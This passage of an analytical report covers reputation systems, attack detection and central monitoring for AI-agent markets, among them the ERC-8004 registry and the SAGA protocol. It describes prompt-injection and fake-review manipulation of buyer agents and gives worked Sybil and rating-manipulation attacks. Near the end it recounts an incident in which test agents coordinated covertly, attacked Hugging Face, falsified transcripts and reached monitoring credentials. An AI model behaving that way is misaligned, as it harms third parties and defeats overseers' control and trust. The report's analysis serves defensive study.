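Ren, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied 400 agents on a square grid. These agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Each one played a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours and then rated them. During training, its reward was

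[β + (1 − β)P] × (payoff from the game),

where P is its reputation, from 0 to 1, and β is a fixed fraction. An agent with a perfect reputation received its full payoff, while one with a reputation of zero received only the fraction β.

In the harder version of the game, each agent got 1 for mutual cooperation, while a lone defector got 1.3 and its victim lost 0.3. Agents trained with rewards that depended on reputations cooperated 98% of the time. The rate was 0% both for agents without reputations and for agents that could see reputations but whose rewards did not depend on them. In an easier version, where a lone defector got 1.1 and its victim lost 0.1, agents that could see reputations cooperated 95% of the time even when their rewards did not depend on them.

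Information about past conduct was therefore enough when the temptation to defect was small, but a larger temptation required a direct penalty. One reason is that these agents could not leave a bad neighbour, so defectors lost no business. In a market, customers can impose that penalty by going elsewhere. An operator would have little reason to train its own agent to value reputation above profit, but a marketplace could create a similar incentive by withholding part of the payment to sellers with poor records.

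The agents also learned to rate one another without shared rules. Training rewarded them partly for agreeing with other agents' ratings. Cooperation was highest when this agreement had a small weight, but giving it as much weight as the game payoffs was harmful. Any rating system that rewards reviewers for matching the majority could have the same problem.

Nobody attacked the system in the main experiments, and every agent kept the same position and neighbours. Unlike the language-model agents, these agents changed substantially as they learned, and their reputations changed with their behaviour. But gradual change is easier to track with ratings than an operator replacing a model overnight.

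### Detecting harmful agents

Reputation can also help a group decide which members to ignore. *SentinelNet* (Feng and Pan, 2025) tested this with eight agents that debated factual, mathematical and medical questions. Three were malicious and tried to lead the group to a wrong answer. Each protected agent used a small language model to score the others' messages, then blocked the lowest scorers for the rest of the debate.

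Feng and Pan used six kinds of attack, three of which they had left out of the detector's training data. By the third round, the groups answered 90–94% of questions correctly under the weaker attacks and 83–88% under the stronger ones, compared with 97–98% when there was no attack. In the abstract, they give detection accuracy as close to 100%, but the detailed results range from 85.9% to 92.1%. Two existing defences scored 68–73% and 74–79%.

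Error rates that are tolerable in this experiment could be a serious problem in an open market if malicious agents are rarer there. The detector wrongly flagged 8–13% of honest agents and missed 9–14% of malicious ones. Suppose it screens 1,000 agents, ten of them malicious, and wrongly flags 10% of the honest agents and misses 11% of the malicious ones. It would catch about nine of the ten malicious agents but also flag 99 honest ones, so more than nine in ten flagged agents would be honest. In the experiment, three in eight agents were malicious, so most flagged agents were malicious.

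A related weakness is that the blocking rule removes a fixed number of the lowest scorers, so it would block some members even if the whole group were honest. The rule makes sense only if the group has good reason to expect attackers.

SentinelNet also differs from the other experiments in that it scores an agent on what it has just written, not on a long record of its work. Feng and Pan needed questions with known answers to train the detector, so the method suits questions of that kind. Training a detector for supplier reports would be harder. Feng and Pan argue that their system would resist attackers who adapt to it, for example by introducing errors gradually, but they did not test this.

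### Buyers faced with invented reviews

A reputation system also needs buyers that can recognise false evidence. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market at Microsoft in which buyer agents searched for restaurants or contractors, exchanged messages with sellers' agents and paid for orders. They then tested whether a seller could win more orders by adding manipulative text to its description:

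| Tactic | Example |
|---|---|
| False credentials | A Michelin listing and a nomination for a cooking award |
| Invented popularity | 50,000 satisfied customers and a made-up review |
| Fear | Warnings of contamination at nearby restaurants |
| Prompt injection | Text posing as a system instruction to choose this seller |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these manipulations. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them, but Gemini was vulnerable to a strong prompt injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Injected instructions often redirected all their payments, and the small models also paid more to sellers with false credentials or invented popularity.

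All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to how often the best current agents would be fooled. The gap between models is still a concern because buyers in an open market choose their own agents, and some will use cheap models that are easier to mislead.

Even Sonnet 4.5's result does not show that it could use a reputation system well, because an agent that ignored every credential and review would also pass this test. A better test would mix genuine reviews with false ones, give buyers a way to check them, and measure whether the buyers ended up with better sellers.

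In the same study, buyers often failed to compare sellers. When three offers arrived one after another, every model favoured the first, choosing it 60–100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5 chose the first offer every time in some conditions. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time.

When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the total benefit to buyers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found.

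This habit could undermine reputation even if every rating were true. The seller of supplier reports has reason to be honest only if most buyers check its record. If buyers accept the first reasonable offer instead, a dishonest seller can do well by answering quickly. Ordinary software could prevent this by looking up the seller's record before releasing payment. Bansal and colleagues' market had no shared record, so the experiment does not show whether agents would have consulted one.

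### What the experiments held fixed

The experiments mostly took for granted the persistent identities and consistent behaviour that Hu and colleagues say AI agents lack.

| Study | Identities | What could change behind a name | False information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren, Fu and colleagues | Fixed | Memory and opinions | No planted liars in the main tests |
| Zhu and colleagues | Fixed | Memory | Mistaken messages, false self-reports and two colluders |
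| Ren, Li and colleagues | Fixed | Behaviour, through gradual learning | No planted liars in the main tests |
| Feng and Pan | Fixed during each debate | Nothing planned | Misleading arguments from three of eight agents |
| Bansal and colleagues | Fixed | Nothing planned | False claims in sellers' own descriptions |

Together, these studies show that language-model agents can respond to reputation and that some do so for the reasons game theory gives. Cooperation can also survive some false reports when the agents are capable and few of them lie. But the studies provide little evidence about whitewashing, Sybil attacks or the sudden replacement of a model, which are the main ways an operator could exploit a reputation system. Zhu and colleagues list changing populations among the questions for future work.

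The missing experiment would let operators make the decisions and keep the profits. Each operator, a person or a capable agent, would run a seller and could at any time switch to a cheaper model, open a new account or create fake buyers to post ratings. Honest newcomers would keep arriving, and real buyers would discover bad work late or not at all. Researchers could run four versions of this market: one with ratings tied to accounts, one with ratings tied to operators, one with deposits and random checks, and one with a central monitor that can ban sellers. They would compare buyers' losses and how many honest newcomers found work, since a system can prevent fraud simply by excluding everyone new.

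Game theory predicts that in such a market, with $20 reports and δ = 0.95, cheating under a succession of new names should stop being profitable once each name costs about $17. The researchers could test this by setting the price of a new account at $5, $15, $20 and $40 and checking whether cheating falls sharply between $15 and $20. If sellers stayed honest even at $5, the reputation system would probably not be the reason. Their honesty might come from the model's training, in which case an operator could remove it by switching models.

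## Measurements of a public reputation registry for agents

ERC-8004 is the closest thing in operation to that missing experiment. Anyone can register an agent, open more accounts and post ratings for a few cents at most, and every entry stays public. Researchers can see who rated whom, but because nobody runs it as an experiment, they can't see how good the work was.

### The three registries

Ethereum is a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain jointly. It also runs small programs called smart contracts. ERC-8004 specifies three of these contracts, which developers deploy once on each compatible blockchain.

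| Registry | What it stores | Who may write to it | What it leaves to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A numbered token for each agent, a payment address, and a link to a file with the agent's name, description and services | Anyone can register an agent; its owner, or an account the owner authorises, can change the entry | Checking that the agent works as described |
| Reputation | A number for each rating, two labels for what it measures, and an optional link to evidence | Any account except the agent's owner and the accounts the owner authorises | Deciding which raters to believe and how to combine their ratings |
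| Validation | A request to check a piece of work, and a verdict | The agent's side makes the request, and the validator it names gives the verdict | Paying validators and penalising bad ones |

A reviewer can withdraw a rating, which marks it as withdrawn without deleting it. Anyone can attach a reply, for example to show that the seller gave a refund. An outsider can therefore check which account posted a rating and that nobody has altered it since, but these checks don't show whether the rating is honest.

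Early drafts gave sellers more control over reviews. In the August 2025 draft of *ERC-8004*, a seller that accepted a task authorised the buyer to leave feedback, and the rating stayed in a file that the buyer hosted. In the *ERC-8004* forum discussion, one developer objected that keeping ratings off the blockchain severely weakened the protocol. Another explained that sellers could not revoke an authorisation because they would otherwise do so after every bad review. A later draft on Ethereum's standards site put scores from 0 to 100 on the blockchain but still required the seller's signature. The deployed version does not require a signature and accepts numbers far outside that range.

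Requiring the seller's signature on each rating stopped strangers from rating a seller they had never dealt with, so dropping the requirement exposed honest sellers to false complaints. But the requirement had never stopped sellers from praising themselves, since a dishonest seller could sign for fifty fake buyers. It had also let sellers avoid bad reviews by refusing to sign for real buyers.

### Registrations and working agents

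In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation entry on three blockchains from the registry's launch in early 2026 to 13 May. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
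| Agents with at least one rating | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |

Across the three blockchains, only about 7% of registered agents had both a valid file and a declared service. This is a generous estimate of the share of working agents, because a declared service may not respond.

Many of the rest are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% of agents have no link to a file, and 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of all registrations. On BNB Smart Chain, more than half of the agents share one template, which describes a trading agent. Bulk registration can be legitimate, however. An account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses.

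### Four conditions for a usable score

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the registry meets none of the four conditions they set for a buyer to rely on an agent's average rating. The ratings must measure the same thing on the same scale, and each must come from a real interaction. A few hostile ratings must not be enough to move the average to an arbitrary value. Manipulation must cost more than it earns.

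The first condition fails because the standard lets reviewers record anything from a star rating to a response time. On Base, 730 of the 764 values above 100 were labelled as revenue. An agent with one rating of 60 out of 100 and one record of $1,600 in revenue would have an average "score" of 830. Using only one label does not always solve the problem. On Ethereum, values labelled "review" had a median of 4, but a quarter were 86 or more, probably because some reviewers used a scale of 0 to 5 and others a scale of 0 to 100.

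The second fails because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average. Suppose an agent has n ratings with mean m, and an attacker wants the mean to be τ. After one more rating, x, the mean is (nm + x)/(n + 1). Setting this equal to τ gives

x = (n + 1)τ − nm.

The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. To bring its mean down to zero, the attacker needs

x = 1,553 × 0 − 1,552 × 99.9 ≈ −155,045.

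The contract accepts any value between −10³⁸ and 10³⁸, so this one rating would cancel all the others. Honest ratings offer almost no protection, because each one only slightly increases the size of the value an attacker has to submit. An agent would need about 10³⁶ honest ratings before the contract's limit prevented the attack.

Capping ratings at 100 would stop this attack but leave a slower one. If the attacker adds k perfect ratings, the mean becomes (nm + 100k)/(n + k), which reaches τ when

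k ≥ n(τ − m)/(100 − τ).

Raising the mean of ten ratings from 80 to 90 takes 10 × 10/10 = 10 perfect ratings. Most agents have far fewer than ten ratings, so the attack is usually easier. On each blockchain, the typical agent rated on a scale of 0 to 100 needed one perfect rating to reach 90, and 68–88% of these agents needed five or fewer.

Lowering a score can take even fewer ratings. If the lowest possible rating is zero, four zeros would pull the mean of those same ten ratings from 80 to below 60. The agent with 1,552 ratings would be much better protected, since it would take 171 zeros to push its mean below 90. But at the median fees on the three blockchains, 171 ratings would cost only between 46 cents and $9.41.

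On the third condition, 98.7% of feedback records on Ethereum, 99.3% on Base and all of those on BNB Smart Chain contained neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers had paid for anything without mentioning it. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever sent the type of transfer that x402 payments use. The other 93.8% may include people who used a free service, paid another way or paid from a different account, but an outsider cannot tell them apart from reviewers who made everything up.

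The fourth condition concerns cost. One rating is usually enough to move a typical agent's score across the threshold of 90, so the attack costs a single transaction fee. The median fee is $0.0027 on Base, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.055 on Ethereum. Agents on Base with traceable payments had received a median of $0.70, or 259 times the cost of the attack. Past income is only a rough guide to what an attacker could gain, and Xiong and colleagues did not establish that any buyer lost money because of a false score. Still, fifty fake reviews on Base for the seller of the supplier report would cost about 14 cents in fees, and a single worthless report brings in $20.

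### Who counts as a fake reviewer

Every new account on these blockchains needs some currency to pay its first fee, and the blockchain records who sent it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. When several reviewers' accounts traced back to the same source, they flagged those reviewers as Sybils, meaning probable fakes under common control.

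| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback that came from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with any flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Rated agents with no other feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some groups of reviewers look automated. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 reviewers with a common funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 agents, roughly three quarters of all feedback on that chain, and 73% of their scores were 70. On Base, one operator funded 80 accounts that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and all but one of those accounts then became inactive.

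But a shared funder is weak evidence of a shared owner. Many people get their first cryptocurrency by withdrawing it from an exchange, which may pay thousands of customers from one account. Suppose 3,000 honest reviewers each funded their account from one of 20 exchange accounts. Nearly all of them would share a funder with another reviewer, and the test would flag them as fakes. A platform that gives new users a little currency would have the same effect. Xiong and colleagues exclude funders that are smart contracts, but do not describe excluding ordinary exchange accounts.

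The paper's own payment data are a reason to treat the test's flags with caution. On Base, 770 feedback records claimed a payment, and 669 of them gave a payment number that matched a real transaction. The test flagged all but 57 of the 770, so it flagged at least 612 of the records that matched. Some reviewers may have copied a stranger's payment number or paid an agent of their own, but others may have been real customers whose accounts a platform had funded.

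The test can also miss fakes. The 80 accounts on Base got their money through a smart contract, a kind of funder the test excludes. Xiong and colleagues found their operator through a separate trace. The flagged percentages are best read as the share of reviewers whose independence is in doubt, and the true share of fakes could be considerably lower.

### Evidence that does not depend on the funding test

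Mafrur and Khusumanegara (2026), in *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy*, studied the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, using data up to 9 April. Only 67 listed a service, and only 628 had any feedback. One account wrote 65.8% of the 980 feedback records. Only 18 agents had feedback from more than one account, so the scores of the other 610 rated agents each reflected one reviewer's opinion.

More than 13,000 agents registered on Ethereum on launch day, so this sample probably contains only first-day registrations, many of which may have been made just to reserve a name. But a later analysis, OB-David's *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, found a similar pattern on Ethereum up to 9 June. Of about 34,000 agents, 95.2% had no reviewers and 4.3% had exactly one. Agents rarely gave each other feedback. A reader commenting on the analysis suggested that much of the agents'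 work might not be recorded on the blockchain. That could explain the sparse record, but a buyer still has only that record to judge agents by.

Xiong and colleagues compared 159 agents rated on both BNB Smart Chain and Base and found almost no correlation (0.05) between their scores on the two blockchains. Nearly all of these agents scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, which leaves little variation to correlate. Even so, a buyer who checked an agent's score on one blockchain would have learned almost nothing about its score on the other.

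### The protocol's defence

The standard's developers never presented the raw average as a measure of trustworthiness. They expected other services to rate the reviewers and compute more sophisticated scores from the public record. The specification warns that unfiltered averages are open to Sybil attacks, and the deployed summary function requires callers to list the reviewers to include. Callers can also select a single label.

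Xiong and colleagues reply that services for rating reviewers do not exist yet, that scores under the same label can use different scales, and that any outside scoring service has to start from the same unreliable feedback. At least one outside scoring service, Helixa, ignores the raw average and computes its own score for agents on Base, so buyers who use that score have to trust Helixa's method.

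Filtering by reviewer is a sound defence in principle, because a buyer that counts only reviewers it already knows can ignore any number of strangers. Scores that start from the buyer's own links work in much the same way. But the buyer may then have ratings for very few agents. The average reviewer on Base had rated 9.3 agents, so a buyer that knew ten such reviewers would have ratings for at most 93 of the 28,592 rated agents. The attacks on the plain average are therefore weak evidence of the risk to a well-connected buyer, but most buyers in a new market are not well connected.

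### What changed after May 2026

The registries kept growing. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records on 26 blockchains as of 3 August. Base had 79% of the feedback. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the identities but about one feedback record for every 20 agents. The paper's identity counts for Base and Ethereum are lower than those from May, so the two studies probably count identities differently, and comparing them would not give a reliable growth rate for registrations.

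The registry had grown by October, when the commercial tracker ASPERN reported 941,317 registrations. Only 22% had a readable description file, so a buyer still could not use most of the entries. ASPERN also tried to contact 2,579 servers that host agents, and 683 answered.

The validation registry matters most for guarantees because it would hold proofs, attestations and the results of reruns. In April, Quicknode's *Contract addresses + ABIs* (2026) listed it as running only on test networks while a working group settled how to handle attestations from secure hardware. When 0G Labs (2026) announced in July that it had brought ERC-8004 to its own blockchain, it had deployed only the identity and reputation registries. Xiong and colleagues' revised paper, from autumn 2026, still reports no validation registry in live use on the three blockchains they studied.

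Launching the validation registry would not by itself settle who checks an agent's work. In the published draft, only the agent's side can request a check, and it chooses the validator. A buyer who received a worthless supplier report could not request a check, and the seller could submit its best report to a lenient validator. *ERC-8294*, a proposed extension, would spread the decision over several validators. It warns that the registry becomes "a more expensive way to write a reputation entry" if a lone validator is bribed or colludes with the agent.

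### Faults that a redesign could fix

Xiong and colleagues make six recommendations, and several would be easy to adopt.

| Recommendation | Fault it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Define one test for whether an agent is live, and hide those that fail | Placeholder identities | A live agent may do bad work |
| Give each label a fixed unit and range, with one standard overall rating | Values on different scales | Reviewers may use the same scale differently |
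| Replace the average with a median or similar measure, cap values and limit each reviewer's influence | One rating can decide the score | One person can still pose as many reviewers |
| Tie each rating to a payment or task that others can verify | Reviews without purchases | An operator can buy from its own agent |
| Make influence more expensive as more money depends on the score | Manipulation for less than a cent | Honest reviewers have to pay too |
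| Group reviewers by funder or verified identity, and cap each group | Fake reviewers | An exchange's customers may have to share one vote |

The first two mostly require agreeing on definitions. The third would stop the attack that uses a single enormous number, and its limit on each reviewer is clearly needed, since one reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. But a median protects an agent only while honest ratings outnumber false ones. The average rated agent on Base has 4.3 ratings. If an agent has four honest ratings, an attacker with five fake accounts can set its median to any value for about 1.4 cents.

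Requiring a real payment is a bigger improvement, though an operator can still pay its own agent and lose only the fees. Counting the total amount paid has the same weakness, because an operator can circulate the same $20 a hundred times to record $2,000 in sales. A marketplace commission would make this expensive. At 5%, those hundred fake sales would cost the operator $100.

Evidence from hotel reviews suggests that tying reviews to purchases reduces faking. In a 2014 study, Dina Mayzlin, Yaniv Dover and Judith Chevalier compared reviews of the same hotels on TripAdvisor, where anyone could post, and Expedia, where only customers could. Small independent hotels, which had the most to gain from faking, had relatively better reviews on TripAdvisor, and hotels near them had relatively worse ones. But Expedia handles the booking itself, while an open registry can confirm only that money moved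 between two accounts.

Raising the cost of a review could also drive away honest reviewers, who gain nothing by posting. Jin and colleagues counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base in 30 days, worth $639,049, or about 5.5 cents each. Posting a rating on Base already costs about 5% of that average payment. If it cost as much as the purchase, few buyers would post one, and most of those who did would have something to gain. A fee based on a review's influence should therefore start near zero for small purchases. A deposit that honest reviewers get back would also discourage them less than a fee.

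Other designs avoid some of these faults from the start. Chard (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, presents Cairn, a platform where agents look up a service before using it and afterwards submit ratings backed by evidence. Cairn gives old ratings less weight and uses a Beta model, a standard way of estimating a success rate from counts of good and bad outcomes. In its simplest form, the score is

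(good + 1)/(good + bad + 2).

Cairn's scoring gives an agent with no record 0.5, and one good rating raises it to 0.67 rather than to the maximum. One bad rating after 1,552 good ones would leave the score at 0.999. Chard tested the scoring in simulations with liars, colluding raters and agents that disguise their bad behaviour, conditions that ERC-8004's plain average could not withstand. However, the simulations cover only attacks their designer thought of, and the formula does not limit how many accounts one person can open.

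### Faults that would remain

Ratings are scarce partly because adoption is low, and no scoring formula can make up for that. On Ethereum, the average rated agent had two ratings. An agent that botches half its jobs has a one-in-four chance of doing two good ones in a row, so even two honest perfect ratings are little reason to trust an agent with a $20,000 study. More trade would fix this if buyers left reviews.

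ERC-8004 makes other weaknesses easy to see, but it did not create them, and they would remain even with a better design and a busy market. The theorems on fake identities apply to any public score that treats all accounts alike. An operator could also replace the model behind a well-rated identity, and a buyer might never notice a missing lawsuit.

Rating inflation is another general weakness, even when every reviewer is a real customer. Apostolos Filippas, John Horton and Joseph Golden (2022) studied an online labour market where ratings rose over time. They attribute much of the rise to buyers' reluctance to harm the person they were rating. As high ratings become normal, a merely good one looks like a complaint, which pushes reviewers to rate higher still. The result can be scores like Airbnb's, which are nearly all 4.5 stars or above.

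Suppose one seller does good work on 95% of jobs and another on 80%, and satisfied buyers give five stars. If disappointed buyers give one star, the sellers average 4.8 and 4.2. If disappointed buyers give four stars instead, the averages are 4.95 and 4.80. The worse seller now has the score that the better one got from strict reviewers, and the gap has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.15.

In the RepuNet experiment, about 90% of the agents' gossip about one another was positive, which suggests that AI buyers are no less reluctant than people to give bad ratings. Too little of the feedback on ERC-8004 comes from identifiable customers to test this. Its scores cluster near 100 on Ethereum, between 70 and 80 on BNB Smart Chain, and at both zero and 100 on Base. Repeated templates could produce all of these patterns even if no buyer was lenient. Random checks by reviewers with no stake in the sale would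 be less prone to leniency, and a working validation registry could publish their results next to the customers' ratings.

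## Central monitoring and its record

Somebody has to appoint neutral reviewers, pay them and act on what they find. The company that owns an online marketplace usually does all of this. It can also close a seller's account, a power that ERC-8004 gives nobody over another owner's agent.

A central monitor can register an agent's operator and compare the agent's activity with that of other agents before restricting or removing it.

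### What a single observer can do

Suppose the operator behind the supplier report opens fifty buyer accounts to praise its own work. In a public registry, outsiders have to guess from funding trails whether one person owns them all. A marketplace that checks identities can refuse the second account, and one that handles payments can see that all fifty draw on the same bank account. Douceur's theorem does not rule out these defenses, because it applies only where no authority vouches for identities.

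A monitor can also detect problems that no single buyer can see. If a hundred sellers invent the same lawsuit because they share a model, a marketplace that keeps copies of what they sell can find the other 99 reports after the first complaint and warn their buyers.

Central monitoring can also act before a cheat is paid. Suppose a seller delivers five worthless reports before anyone complains. If the marketplace holds every payment for two weeks and the complaints arrive in that time, it can refund all five buyers. The seller would still be paid for a report containing an invented lawsuit if the invention came to light only after six months.

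To do any of this, the monitor needs access to the agents' activity, some legal or commercial power over their operators, the competence to recognise a problem, and honesty. Access is already incomplete. Futurum Group's *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization* finds that the systems Microsoft, Amazon and Google have introduced for identifying agents each give real visibility only within that company's own platform. An agent that works across all three leaves part of its record with each company.

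### SAGA

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, present one of the few designs for central governance of agents that its designers have built, tested and formally analysed. A central service called the Provider keeps a register of users and agents and controls which agents may contact each other. If Maria's buyer agent wants to order a supplier report, the process runs like this:

1. Maria and the seller's operator each register as users. The Provider relies on an outside service to confirm that each is a real person, and stores a certificate for each one's public key.
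2. Each of them registers an agent by signing its name, device, network address and keys. The Provider checks the signatures and signs the record. The seller's operator also uploads a stock of one-time keys and a contact policy, which lists who may contact its agent and how many keys each of them may use.
3. Maria's agent asks the Provider for access to the seller. If the policy allows it, the Provider hands over the seller's address and a single one-time key.
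4. The two agents use that key to agree on a shared secret. The seller's agent creates an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and encrypts it with the secret.
5. Maria's agent attaches the token to each request. When the token runs out, the agent has to ask the Provider for another key.

The shared secret comes from a method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange. In its textbook form, the seller has a secret number a for the one-time key and publishes gᵃ, while Maria's agent has a secret number b and publishes gᵇ, with all arithmetic modulo a large prime. Each side can then compute the same value,

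(gᵃ)ᵇ = (gᵇ)ᵃ = gᵃᵇ,

but an eavesdropper who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ cannot feasibly do so. The token also names the key of Maria's agent, so it is useless to a thief who steals the token alone. A thief who also copies the agent's keys can do whatever the agent could.

The contact policy limits how much damage a hijacked agent can do. If the seller allows Maria's agent 15 keys and each token covers ten requests, the agent can make at most 150 requests before the seller's operator has to renew its allowance. Longer-lasting tokens save time but leave a hijacked agent free for longer. For m requests with Q requests per token, the added delay is

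(round trip to the Provider + cryptography) × ⌈m/Q⌉.

If each new token requires a 150-millisecond round trip and 7 milliseconds of cryptography, 100 requests take an extra 15.7 seconds when each needs a new token, and an extra 1.57 seconds when each token covers ten requests.

Users can deactivate their own agents at any time, but not anyone else's. To shut out a stranger's agent, a user changes the contact policy, and the Provider stops issuing keys to that agent. But messages between agents do not pass through the Provider, so the receiving agent must itself reject any token it has already issued. Otherwise, the stranger's agent can keep using the token until it runs out.

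### What was proved about SAGA, and what was measured

In slides for a 2026 security conference, Syros and colleagues report modelling the protocol in Verifpal and ProVerif, two programs that search for attacks on cryptographic protocols. They proved that outsiders cannot forge a registration, impersonate a registered agent or read the messages between two agents. The proofs assume an attacker who can intercept any message and invent new ones but cannot break the encryption. The guarantee is verifiable because anyone with the models can rerun the check. It covers only the protocol, so a bug in the software could still break it.

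Syros and colleagues also tried eight attacks on a working version of SAGA. It blocked seven, including attempts to use a stolen token or impersonate another agent. In the eighth, a malicious agent with a valid token got through, as the design allows, but could act only until the token expired. The protocol added less than 0.6% to the time agents took to schedule meetings, file expenses or write a blog post. The researchers estimated that the system could handle about 270 million agents with the register split across seven groups of servers.

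Maria could not tell from any of this whether the supplier report is sound. The Provider does not see the agents' conversations, and defending against prompt injection was explicitly not a goal.

The claim that SAGA prevents Sybil attacks is also overstated. One user can register many agents under different names, and the outside identity service determines how many accounts one person can open. Syros and colleagues suggest OpenID Connect, which lets a website accept a login from a company such as Google, but many people have several such logins.

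### If the Provider is dishonest

The guarantees assume that the Provider follows the rules, although it may try to learn from what it sees. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) drops that assumption. Laws and two of SAGA's researchers, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, carried out 16 attacks that a compromised Provider could mount. For example, it could admit users without checking who they are, so that nobody could trace their agents to a person. It could also tell an owner that it had deactivated a dangerous agent while leaving the agent active.

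They then built and measured three basic defences:

| Defence | Who runs it | How it works | Requests handled, compared with SAGA | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine agreement | Several copies of the Provider | More than two thirds of the copies must agree on each change | About 1% | Any copy can still leak private data |
| Monitoring | The cloud company that hosts the Provider | Software compares each request with the resulting change in the database | About 95% | The cloud company must be honest and see all the traffic |
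| Auditing | Ordinary users | Users submit test requests whose correct answers they know | About 85% | The Provider must be unable to recognise the tests |

Byzantine agreement is more practical than one would expect from the 1%. In a test with agents and servers on several continents, it raised the delay for setting up contact from 0.32 to 2.45 seconds, while the language models needed 8 to 34 seconds to do the work. But it helps only if the copies fail independently, and if one company runs all of them, its management can corrupt them all with one order.

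In the auditing scheme, a user might deactivate a test agent and then try to contact it. If the attempt succeeds, the Provider has broken the rules. Suppose an auditor makes m checks every δ seconds (δ here is a length of time, not a discount factor), the Provider cheats on a fraction α of requests, and a check detects cheating with probability q. The expected time until the auditor catches it is

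δ/(1 − (1 − αq)ᵐ).

With four checks every 15 seconds and perfect detection, a Provider that cheats on 30% of requests is caught after about 20 seconds on average, and one that cheats on 1% is caught after just over six minutes.

The formula holds only if the Provider treats auditors like everyone else. A Provider that wants to harm one company can cheat only on that company's requests, and no auditor will notice unless the company runs its own checks. Targeted abuse is probably more likely than random cheating, because a Provider gains little by cheating at random.

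### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through a difficult cybersecurity test in which they were supposed to work in isolation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They seem to have been looking mainly for information on how the test was scored. METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

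OpenAI was far better placed to monitor its agents than anyone monitoring an open population would be. It owned the agents and the computers they ran on, could read their recorded reasoning and could switch them all off. It also received several warnings, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

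| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, which staff trace to agents using a message board; they let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff open a security incident; their repairs happen to erase the board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
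| 11 July | The main attack on Hugging Face begins |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

OpenAI had access and control, but its staff did not put the evidence together. The company says the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents' communication mattered. Eight days passed between the start of the main attack and the alert that led OpenAI to stop it. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so this part rests largely on the company's own account. That account is unflattering enough to be credible, though OpenAI chose what to include.

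Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. A monitor that depends on agents reporting one another could therefore miss the cases where many of them cooperate.

The records were also not fully reliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. There was too much material for people to read, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which often made mistakes. According to Axios, the attackers also reached credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A monitor should keep its logs and controls where the agents it watches cannot change them.

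These agents were trying to break into software because the test required it, and OpenAI had relaxed its usual safeguards. Agents that write supplier reports would have less reason to attack anyone. But in an open market, the late-May observation, the June alert and the July outage might have happened at three different companies, with nobody able to connect them.

Central control did help once OpenAI understood what was happening, because the company could stop the tests and lock away the model mainly responsible. Investigators could also reconstruct much of the incident because one company held the transcripts. If 1,200 unrelated operators had run the agents, many of those records might not have existed.

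Monitoring may also become more difficult as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an incident in which agents it was testing went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access and introduced monitoring during tests.

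### The Moltbook exposure

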